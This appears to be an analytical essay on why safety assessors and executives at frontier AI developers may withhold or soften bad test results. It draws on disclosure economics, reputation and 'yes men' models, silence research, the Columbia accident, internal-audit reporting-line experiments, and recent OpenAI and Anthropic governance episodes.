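Suppose a test rates a model's danger from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely. The developer wants readers to think the danger is low, and can either publish the verified result or say nothing. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 3, so a developer with a 1 or a 2 would do better by publishing. Silence would then mean a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a developer with a 3 would publish too. Silence would then mean a 4 or a 5, and a developer with a 4 would publish to avoid being taken for a 4.5. Only a developer with a 5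 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can treat silence as a 5. Economists call this process unravelling.

Full disclosure needs readers who know that a result exists and are sceptical enough to assume the worst if it is withheld. It also needs evidence that can prove what the developer wants to prove, and safety tests often can't provide it. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays well but not that she plays badly, since listeners may suspect her of making mistakes on purpose. Similarly, a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have had weak tools or half-hearted testers. OpenAI's practice of treating each round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability reflects this. A developer that wants to look safe can therefore get conclusive evidence mainly that its model is dangerous. Sobel's slides on the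 Crawford and Sobel model, *Cheap Talk* (2007), show that being able to prove claims only in the unwelcome direction adds no outcomes to those that cheap talk already allows.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts even though publishing them wouldn't reduce their firms' earnings. He concluded that they can do so because investors don't know whether they have a forecast to publish. In the test example, suppose that half of all developers have no result and readers can't tell which. Readers then estimate a silent developer's result at about 3.4. Developers with a 1, 2 or 3 still publish, while those with a 4 or a 5 stay silent because readers will assume a better result. If only a tenth of developers had no result, readers would make a worse estimate, about 4.3, and a developer with a 4 would publish too.

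Readers can therefore learn a lot by checking whether a test took place, even if they never see the score. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether the firm has information. If an auditor confirmed only that a developer had run a particular cyber evaluation, the developer would find it harder to stay silent about the result.

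Whether a developer benefits from not testing depends on what happens to bad results, though Dye's argument is often taken to mean that it does benefit. In the example with half the developers untested, a developer that tests in secret does better on average than one that doesn't test (readers rate it 2.6 instead of 3.4), because it can publish good results and hide bad ones. Not testing is better for the developer when it can't hide a bad result. Suppose a law makes developers publish every result they have but doesn't require any tests, and allows the release of any model rated 3 or lower. Readers would rate an untested model at 3, so the developer could release it. Testing the model would add a 40% chance of a 4 or a 5, which would block the release.

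If untested models are presumed dangerous, developers no longer benefit from not knowing a model's risks. OpenAI has partly adopted this approach by treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

Developers can also run a test but look less closely. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models a sender who chooses how much to learn before reporting, where learning more takes more resources. A sender who would otherwise have withheld detail instead studies the question less closely. Comparing an assessor's report with their private beliefs would then reveal nothing wrong, because the assessor never learned what they would have left out.

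### Agreeing with the boss

In the models so far, the writer cares about the reader's decision, but writers also care about what the reader thinks of them. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that motivates workers with rewards based on supervisors' subjective judgments. A supervisor who doesn't know the right answer can only compare a worker's report with their own opinion. This is a reasonable way to detect laziness, since someone who hasn't done the work will usually be further from the supervisor's opinion. But it also gives workers a reason to move their reports towards what they think the supervisor believes.

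If an assessor's tests point to 0.65 but the assessor has heard the head of safety guess 0.30 in a meeting, the assessor would gain by reporting a number in between. Even a head of safety who has no interest in an early launch and wants the truth would take the report as partial confirmation of their guess, although the guess influenced the number reported.

Prendergast's model applies better to safety assessment than to many other jobs. A sales manager finds out within months whose forecast was right, but a head of safety may never learn whether an estimate of 0.65 or 0.30 was closer, and so can judge the assessor by little except their own opinion. The model also predicts that firms will leave more decisions to the people at the top, which makes sense if subordinates mostly repeat what their superiors already think.

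Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, so the distortion comes from how a firm rewards its staff and can be avoided. A simpler precaution, which the experiments on accountability also support, is for supervisors to withhold their own estimates until the assessor has filed a report.

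### How an honest assessor can understate risk

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that concern for future credibility can make an otherwise honest adviser lie. The same concern should also improve reporting when a writer deals with the same readers repeatedly, because misleading them today will make them harder to convince next time.

His adviser makes two reports to a decision maker. In a safety version, an assessor reports to an executive on an AI model that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the assessor's tests are right 75% of the time. The executive wants to match the precautions to the actual probability of danger. The executive thinks there is an 80% chance that the assessor has the same aim, and a 20% chance that the assessor is an alarmist who always wants as many restrictions as possible. After the first decision, everyone finds out whether the model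 was dangerous, and the executive reconsiders how much to trust the assessor before the second report.

Suppose that honest assessors report what their tests show and alarmists always warn. Bayes' rule then gives the executive's new level of trust:

- After a warning that proves right, trust falls from 80% to 75%.
- After a false alarm, it falls to 50%.
- After a report of "safe", it rises to 100%, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

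An alarmist would never report "safe", so that report raises the executive's trust in the assessor whether or not it proves right. Even a correct warning lowers trust, because alarmists give correct warnings more often than honest assessors do. An honest assessor who wants the executive to listen next time therefore has a reason to report "safe" when the tests indicate danger.

With these numbers, the temptation to suppress a warning is weak. Morris's equations imply that an assessor who cares only about good decisions would do so only if the second decision mattered about 34 times as much as the first. Morris notes that his model guarantees a complete loss of information only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. The model would therefore be a poor explanation for why a team hides evidence of a possible catastrophe. It would better explain why a team lets a minor concern go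 so that people will listen to the team later.

But assessors may also want a promotion or a place in launch meetings. Morris points out that his analysis of the first report doesn't depend on why the adviser cares about reputation, so the temptation could be much stronger than this calculation suggests if seeming alarmist hurts an assessor's career. The temptation also grows the more often honest assessors falsely say "safe" to protect their reputations, because the executive then relies less on the word and a false report does less harm. In the extreme case, the executive learns nothing from either report.

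Ignoring reputation would not necessarily be better. The executive's suspicion also makes real alarmists more careful, and over time it helps the executive identify them. Morris finds that whether these benefits outweigh the harm to honest advice depends on the circumstances.

The direction of the distortion depends on what readers suspect. Outside critics may suspect assessors of playing down risks for their employer, so an honest assessor writing for them would be tempted to exaggerate the danger. Morris also considers an adviser whom readers suspect of bias in either direction. If only two findings are possible, the adviser still reports honestly. With a wider range of findings, he expects messages to cluster in the middle. An assessor who worries about looking alarmist to executives and complacent to the public might likewise describe the risk as moderate.

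Morris identifies several conditions that would make honest reports more likely. The decision maker could commit in advance to rewarding accurate advice, or to a rule for acting on it. Some advisers dislike lying in itself, which is one way professional norms could help. Reputation can also enforce honesty if advisers can prove afterwards what they saw. A dated log could prove that a model broke into 14 of 40 networks, but not that the assessor's estimate at the time was 65%. If developers keep good logs, assessors are therefore more likely to shade their interpretation of the scores than the scores themselves.

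## Reporting to managers and to the board

Most of the economic models above have one writer and one reader. In a company, however, a test result may pass from an assessor to a team lead, a head of safety and a chief executive before any director hears of it. If each of those three managers passes on a worrying detail 80% of the time, the director hears it only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

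The usual remedy is to let the people who assess risk report directly to the board. Researchers have tested this with internal auditors, and the results are disappointing. Like the earlier experiments, these tests did not involve AI developers. Outsiders learn about reporting inside AI companies mostly from testimony and the press.

### Why people hold back bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment in which participants learned that another student, Glen, should phone home for either good or bad news. When Glen arrived, participants were more likely to mention good news than bad. Some of those with bad news told him about the call without saying what kind of news it was, which is close to what a hedged report does. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

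The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes two researchers who wanted to show that people avoid passing on bad news simply because it is bad. They tried to exclude other motives for staying silent, such as an expected reward or punishment, or the recipient's past behaviour towards the messenger. An assessor who brings a bad test result to an executive usually has several of those motives too.

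Asking seems to help. Vaswani (2014), a student's summary of the experiment, reports that all but one participant passed on the message once Glen prompted them. A director who asks for the most worrying result might likewise hear about something the written summary left out.

Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) reports an experiment with 165 pairs of women, which found this reluctance among both friends and strangers. The results fitted best with messengers worrying about how they would look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people in which the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email. The channel made no difference, and the results fitted better with a private fear of distressing the recipient. If that fear is the main reason, replacing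 meetings with written forms may not help much.

People also hold back bad news from recipients they will never meet. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important. Madrid was the exception. This is discouraging for safety reporting, where important messages most need to arrive.

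### How silence becomes normal

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, tried to explain why employees across whole organisations stay silent. They start with managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that management knows best, that employees mainly look after themselves, and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers keep decisions at the top and set up few channels for criticism. Employees then compare their experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Once that belief is common, a newcomer may stay silent without testing it, and the managers take the silence for agreement.

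Morrison and Milliken proposed a theory and did not test it. James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at what employees actually believe. They interviewed nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company and then developed surveys to measure the beliefs they had found. Employees took several rules for granted:

- Don't criticise something your boss may have helped to create.
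- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other known influences. People may bring them from earlier jobs, so a head of safety who has never punished anyone for speaking up can still hear few concerns from staff.

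The rule about solid data is probably the most harmful in safety work, because early warnings rarely come with solid data. The assessor in the earlier example, whose model fell one break-in short of the agreed indicator, could easily decide the case is too weak to bother the chief executive with.

### Columbia and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing. Engineers who saw the strike on film wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take.

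The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, counted three unsuccessful requests for images. Managers wanted to know whether the images were a mandatory requirement. The engineers could not show that they were without knowing how bad the damage was, which they needed the images to determine. The investigators concluded that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

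Each report upward also gave less weight to the engineers' doubts. Their software predicted that the foam could go right through the shuttle's protective tiles. They had reasons to think that the software exaggerated damage, but the tests behind it had used far smaller debris. One of their slides had a reassuring title about the test data, while its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests, a 640-fold difference. A manager who had heard the briefing then told the mission's senior managers that the strike did not threaten the flight, without mentioning that difference.

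Rodney Rocha, one of the engineering team's leaders, drafted but never sent an email saying that the refusal to get images bordered on irresponsible. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Not doing so was one of the rules Detert and Edmondson found at the technology company they studied.

The burden of proof matters just as much when the evidence is a probability, such as that assessor's 65% estimate that the model has reached the High threshold. The estimate can't settle the question, so the launch goes ahead if executives require proof that the model has reached the threshold, but must wait for safeguards if they require proof that it hasn't. OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out, which puts the burden on those who want to launch without more safeguards. But the burden can shift back to assessors when they ask for more time, because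 the best argument for two more weeks of testing would be the results of that testing.

The investigators also criticised NASA's reporting lines, because its safety staff depended for funding on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

### Testing a direct line to the board

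Internal auditors check whether their employer's controls work, such as those against fraud. Like safety assessors at AI developers, they judge the risks of an organisation that pays them. A company's audit committee is a group of directors who oversee its accounts and auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after several large accounting scandals, gave these committees much more authority over internal audit.

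James surveyed bank lending officers for *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* and found that they expected less protection against fraudulent accounts from in-house auditors who reported to senior management than from those who reported only to the board's audit committee. The survey measured the lenders' trust and did not examine what the auditors wrote.

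In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) had 172 experienced internal auditors assess the risk of fraud, varying how high the risk was and who would receive the report. Auditors felt more personal threat when they reported high risk directly to the board's audit committee than when they reported it to management, and this led them to give the committee lower risk ratings than they would have given management.

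One plausible reason directors seem more threatening than managers is that a manager can quietly fix a problem, whereas a committee may open an investigation. The managers under investigation will still be the auditor's colleagues afterwards. The auditor may also have to defend the rating to powerful people they rarely meet. IIA Netherlands, the Dutch institute for internal auditors, also points to research in which auditors often keep quiet for fear of personal consequences.

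Norman and colleagues also tried breaking the fraud assessment into parts, a method already tried with external auditors. With internal auditors, it did not have the same effects or bring the expected benefits. A more detailed form may therefore do little to help assessors who worry mainly about who will read their assessment.

A second experiment seems to point the other way. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, gave 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry a case about a major investment. Management and the audit committee wanted different things, and the auditors had to rate the business risks and make a recommendation. The researchers varied the reporting line and whether the company used internal audit as a "management training ground", where people spend a few years before they move into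 management jobs.

When auditors had no such career ahead of them, their risk ratings did not differ significantly between the two reporting lines. Auditors who expected such a career had the most to gain from pleasing managers, and their ratings matched management's preferences more closely when they reported to management than when they reported to the board's committee.

Both results make sense if auditors pay attention to whoever can help or hurt them, and not only to whoever the report is addressed to. In the investment case, the auditors knew what each audience wanted. Under Tetlock's model, they would move towards the views of the people they answer to, and the prospect of a management job gives them a further reason to do so. A high fraud rating, however, comes close to accusing someone in the company, so the auditor may care less about the committee's opinion than about what it will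 do with the report.

This explanation comes after the fact, and none of these experiments tested it directly. It also has to account for the investment study's unexpected finding that auditors made more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, which is closer to what Norman and colleagues found. Risk ratings and recommendations can evidently respond differently to the same reporting line, so a board that wants to know how far its assessors are accommodating someone should look at both.

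Giving the board more power does not solve the problem either. In *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, Rose, Rose and Norman (2013) asked 74 internal auditors whether they would resist management's aggressive policy on recording revenue. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with management. The study also varied the board's control over these promotions, and giving the board more control made the auditors even less objective. Perhaps ambitious auditors did not expect directors to reward someone who made trouble. At an AI company, directors who approve senior appointments could have the same effect without meaning to.

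Two later studies make any simple rule look doubtful:

- Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, found some support for the direct line. Auditors were somewhat less likely to call a flaw in a specific process a material weakness, meaning a serious failure of control, when management had the main influence over internal audit.
- Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, surveyed experienced auditors in the United States and India. Those on their way to management rated fraud and control risks about the same as career auditors did, and combining career track with reporting line made no significant difference.

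The experiments are small. Hoos and colleagues split 79 auditors across four combinations of conditions, which left only about 20 in each group. Gramling and Schneider note that their participants had no pay or job at stake. The studies show that a direct line to the board does not reliably produce candid ratings, but they are too inconsistent to establish that it usually makes ratings worse.

The head of an audit team can also influence its decisions. Hoos, Kochetova-Kozloski and D'Arcy (2013), in *'Serving Two Masters' and the Chief Audit Executive's Communication*, varied whether the chief auditor's message to staff stressed cutting costs or effective controls. The message biased the auditors' decisions, and more so when the task was complex and ambiguous enough for them to justify almost any answer. On such tasks, they removed more controls and designed less effective processes. Safety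 assessments involve many such tasks. If a head of safety keeps mentioning the launch date, the effect will probably be strongest on questions such as whether a failed test reflects a weak model or weak tools.

### When a strict board hears less

Chief executives, as well as assessors, decide what directors know. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modeled a chief executive who has information that the board needs. The board advises the chief executive, but it also monitors them and may take over a decision. Sharing information brings better advice but makes it easier for the board to interfere, so a chief executive who values control has to weigh the two.

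A simplified example shows how this can backfire. Suppose a chief executive gains 10 from good advice and loses 40 from losing control of a decision, and an uninformed board can neither advise nor intervene. If an informed board intervenes with probability *p*, the chief executive shares the information only when 40*p* is less than 10, so *p* must be below 25%. The chief executive therefore tells everything to a board that would intervene 20% of the time, and that board stops one project in five. A stricter board that would intervene 30% of the time stops no projects, because the chief executive tells it nothing.

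Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes serve shareholders better than an independent one. They also look at countries where companies have two boards, one of which specialises in monitoring. Separating monitoring from advising makes it less risky for a chief executive to ask for advice.

Their result does not apply straightforwardly to catastrophic risks. The model is about shareholder value, but many victims of a dangerous AI system would own no shares in the company. A friendly board that hears about a serious danger and lets the launch go ahead has not protected them. The model also assumes that the chief executive can choose what to disclose. If a company's rules require every full assessment to go to the directors, the chief executive loses much of that choice, though discussion of the assessment can still be more or less frank.

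### What OpenAI's board heard about safety reviews

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. It said that he had not been consistently candid with the directors and that this had hindered their work. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those three, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not tell how well these worked or what needed to change. Bret Taylor, who had become chair of the board, answered that an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. According to the summary that OpenAI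 published, the review found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

Toner and Taylor may disagree less than they seem to. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because it cannot check what he tells it about safety reviews, even if it does not believe that any particular product is unsafe.

According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told directors that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that it had approved only one. Hagey also writes that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without that board's approval, and that a director learned this from an employee after a long meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. In both cases the directors got the information from outside the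 official briefing.

Ilya Sutskever found it hard to speak up about Sam Altman even as a director and chief scientist of OpenAI. He eventually wrote a long memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said he had considered acting for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Research on silence would predict such a delay. He also said that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked it with others involved. Such checks matter because information from a private channel can also be wrong.

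All of these people took part in a bitter dispute, so their accounts need some caution. The story does fit Adams and Ferreira, since the board had the power and the will to dismiss its chief executive. It fits equally well with poor record-keeping at a small company that had grown very fast.

### How long assessors have to look

Directors can also be badly informed because the assessors had no time to find out more. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were complete. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

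In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to assess OpenAI's new models. GPT-4's testers had about six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

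Automation could well explain much of the difference in testing time, and longer tests aren't necessarily better. But a director who hears only that "testing is complete" cannot tell whether it took a week or six months. A report could easily state how many days the team had, which tests it dropped, and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

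OpenAI's dispute with the Financial Times in August 2026 over whether it had disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about what "disbanded" means. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times had reported that senior staff within existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. TNW notes that nobody disputes that arrangement and that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

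Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Heidecke had already left in July, when OpenAI folded safety back into research. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Some months earlier, OpenAI had also broken up a seven-person team that promoted its mission and moved the members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

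The new structure may have advantages. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and that many security departments have moved their specialists in with the engineers. In August, after the reported change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, so the company could evidently still act on a warning.

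The drawback, in TNW's reading, is that no single team now has the whole picture. A specialist who sees only the cyber results and another who sees only the biology results may each find their own part tolerable. But who decides these specialists' pay and promotion matters most for candour, and OpenAI has not published that. If the head of safety decides, the specialists may be in much the same position as before. If a research manager with a model to ship decides, they look more like the auditors with a management career ahead, whose ratings leaned towards management when they reported to it.

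Frequent reorganisation may make it harder for assessors to know which managers want to hear bad news, because they learn this over time and have to start again whenever the managers change. Morrison and Milliken's theory also suggests that staff will draw conclusions from who leaves and who stays, even if the departures had nothing to do with safety.

### What the directors and trustees can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, oversees the company's safety decisions. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Its strongest powers come from terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation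 and can require safeguards or stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter is not on the for-profit company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives its information.

The Preparedness Framework also lets the committee review decisions and demand reports from OpenAI's leadership. On paper, this makes it a strict monitor, which Adams and Ferreira warn may be given less information. Its right to demand information and Kolter's access to meetings help counter that risk, although the committee still has to know which reports to request. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to say, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the committee uses its powers. Neither can most assessors, who might speak more freely if they knew that an earlier warning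 had made a difference.

Anthropic relies partly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust for oversight. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Under version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in April 2026, they can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief them regularly.

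These newer powers concern information and do not let the trustees block a release. They could still matter a good deal, because a trustee who doubts a briefing can have someone else examine the report. OpenAI's committee has more direct control over a launch, while Anthropic's trustees have a clearer way to check what they hear without relying on the chief executive. The trustees' independence is also limited, because a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust without their consent.

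More companies may soon have a board committee, because the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for one. The auditor experiments suggest that the details of such a committee will matter more than its existence. *Internal Auditors' Evaluation of Fraud Factors in Planning an Audit*, an experiment published in 2008, found that auditors responded to the quality of the audit committee as well as to management's financial incentives.

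### Proposals for internal audit

Some researchers want AI developers to add another group of employees to check the assessors and everyone else who manages risk. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a chief auditor who reports to the board and examines the company's models, the systems around them, or its governance. They hope this would help companies follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

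Few developers have promised anything like this. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, seven got 0% for internal audit. The scores measure published commitments, so a company might do more than it describes in its framework.

Such auditors could help with the losses described above. The directors who had to ask for paperwork to learn which GPT-4 features had passed review would have had someone to check for them. An auditor could also record how long the tests took and whether anyone removed a warning between the first draft and the version the board received. These checks require less judgment than estimating catastrophic risk, so their results are harder to slant.

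A reporting line to the board is central to these proposals, and the experiment by Norman and colleagues is the main reason to be cautious about it. If auditors feel threatened when they bring a high rating to directors, a company could try to make such reports routine, for example by having auditors send the board every rating each quarter so that a high one stands out less. Directors could also ask about low ratings as often as high ones. Nobody has tested whether either step would reduce the threat.

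Careers would be harder to arrange. Auditors who check dangerous-capability tests need rare technical skills, and people with those skills can usually get better-known jobs in research. A company might be tempted to lend researchers to the audit team for a year or two and then take them back. Rose and colleagues and Hoos and colleagues found this kind of training ground harmful, although Chacko found no effect. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief auditor, with outside specialists for some of the work. Those specialists would not need a promotion from the company, but they might want another contract from it.

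Gomez and colleagues expect audits of governance to be the cheapest and least disruptive, and their results to stay valid longest. These audits would cover board oversight, safety committees and the right to overrule those committees. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost more, can delay releases, and go out of date as models and attack methods change.

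However, internal auditors may be least candid about governance. Gramling and Schneider found that auditors were less likely to report a material weakness in the "tone at the top", meaning the example that leaders set, than one in a specific process. They also warn that auditors overseen by the audit committee may under-report the committee's own weaknesses. An AI company that started with governance audits because they were easy could get a series of clean reports on the people who receive them. It would be safer for outside specialists to assess the board and the chief executive, and for the in-house team to assess systems and procedures.

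Annual audits can also come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover three releases after the fact. They also consider quarterly, rapid and continuous audits. More frequent audits would reach the board in time to affect a decision, but they would take time from safety teams that, if the press reports are right, sometimes have only days to test a model.

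## When a finding would delay or stop a release

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold usually know that a "yes" can postpone a launch or stop training until new safeguards are ready. Even if they have no wish to deceive anyone, they must decide how sure they need to be before saying "yes", and that depends partly on the consequences.

### How sure a company has to be

Suppose a company puts the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at *p*. It can make two mistakes. If it declares the threshold crossed and is wrong, the false alarm costs *C*. If it doesn't declare and is wrong, the miss costs *M*. On average, declaring costs (1 − *p*)*C* and not declaring costs *pM*, so declaring is cheaper when

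*pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a miss would be equally harmful, the company should declare a finding whenever its probability is above 50%. If a false alarm would lead to a long pause that does nine times as much harm as a miss, the company should declare a finding only above 90%.

The earlier assessor thought there was a 65% chance that a model had reached the High threshold. A company that considered a false alarm and missing a real crossing equally bad would declare High, and one facing the long pause would not. Both could leave the estimate at 65% in their internal reports. But the public often learns only the determination, and for the company facing the pause, "not crossed" covers every probability up to 90%. If all probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the models it declared safe would have an average 45% chance of having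 reached the threshold, compared with 25% for the other company.

The rule can also be used to infer how a company weighs the two errors from the probability at which it acts. A company that acts on a 5% chance is behaving as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The cut-off for declaring a danger depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose the company loses 9 from a false alarm, while from a miss it loses 1 and everyone else loses 90. The company's cut-off is then a 90% probability of danger, but counting everyone's losses lowers it to 9/(9 + 91), or 9%. Fines and lawsuits can narrow this gap by making the company bear some of the losses to others.

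The simple rule leaves out the company's losses from a pause when the model really is dangerous. If a pause costs the company *K* either way, and prevents harm worth *H* when the model is dangerous, then declaring is worthwhile only when *pH* > *K*. If *K* is larger than *H*, the company would never declare, even if it were certain of the danger. This might happen because the company is selfish, or because it believes a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, so a pause would prevent very little harm.

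This would matter little if tests pushed *p* close to 0 or 1, but they often don't, and then the costs can decide the answer. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

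### Pressure on Anthropic's assessments

Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and led the drafting of version 3.0, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), published the same day, he gave a long personal account of what had been wrong with the old policy.

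Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research within two years. Most people understood the old policy to require Anthropic, once that happened, to protect its model weights (the files needed to run a copy) from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

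As a result, he writes, the company's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". Declaring a threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic (a huge *K*) and, in his view, would have done the public little good (a small *H*). He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

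This evidence is unusually direct because Karnofsky worked on the assessments, but it is one person's testimony. He had been pushing for the new policy for a year, so he had a reason to emphasize the old one's faults, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But an employee has little to gain from saying publicly that his company's risk assessments were under pressure, and he could have argued for the change without saying so.

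His view that the calls stayed reasonable is the hardest part to check. Someone who had partly persuaded themselves, as people did in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, would sincerely call their judgments reasonable. "Reasonable" is also a weak standard inside the zone of ambiguity, where competent people could defend either 30% or 70%.

Judgments about safeguards also leave room for interpretation. Karnofsky recalls that some colleagues thought Anthropic's existing security standard required protection even against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it didn't. He presents this as confusion and does not say that anyone exploited it. But a company that wants to declare its safeguards adequate can do so more easily if its standard allows a less demanding reading.

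Karnofsky doesn't think consequences always distort safety assessments. The same policy required Anthropic to make it much harder for users to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy. He thinks the policy worked here because the target was ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for the world record.

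### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 made an unwelcome finding cheaper for Anthropic. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the two versions in detail. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published their analysis, but they speak for themselves. The main differences for an assessor are these:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't provide the safeguards that a threshold calls for | It pauses development and deployment | No commitment to pause; it explains in a Risk Report why it is going ahead |
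| Competitors lack similar safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, under an "escape clause" in a footnote | Anthropic starts from a lower level, and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protection of weights from state-level theft | A requirement at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research thresholds | Automating an entry-level remote researcher; then a dramatic acceleration of progress | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
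| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security and other safety work. The company promises to grade its progress publicly but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

Karnofsky argues that these changes make honesty easier. Under the old policy, Anthropic constantly needed to argue that its models were below a threshold or that its safeguards met the matching standard. A Risk Report only has to describe the current level of risk, "whatever it is". He also says he would not have been excited to work on Risk Reports under the old rules. The cheap talk models lead to a similar conclusion, since a writer who loses less from an unwelcome message can tell the reader more.

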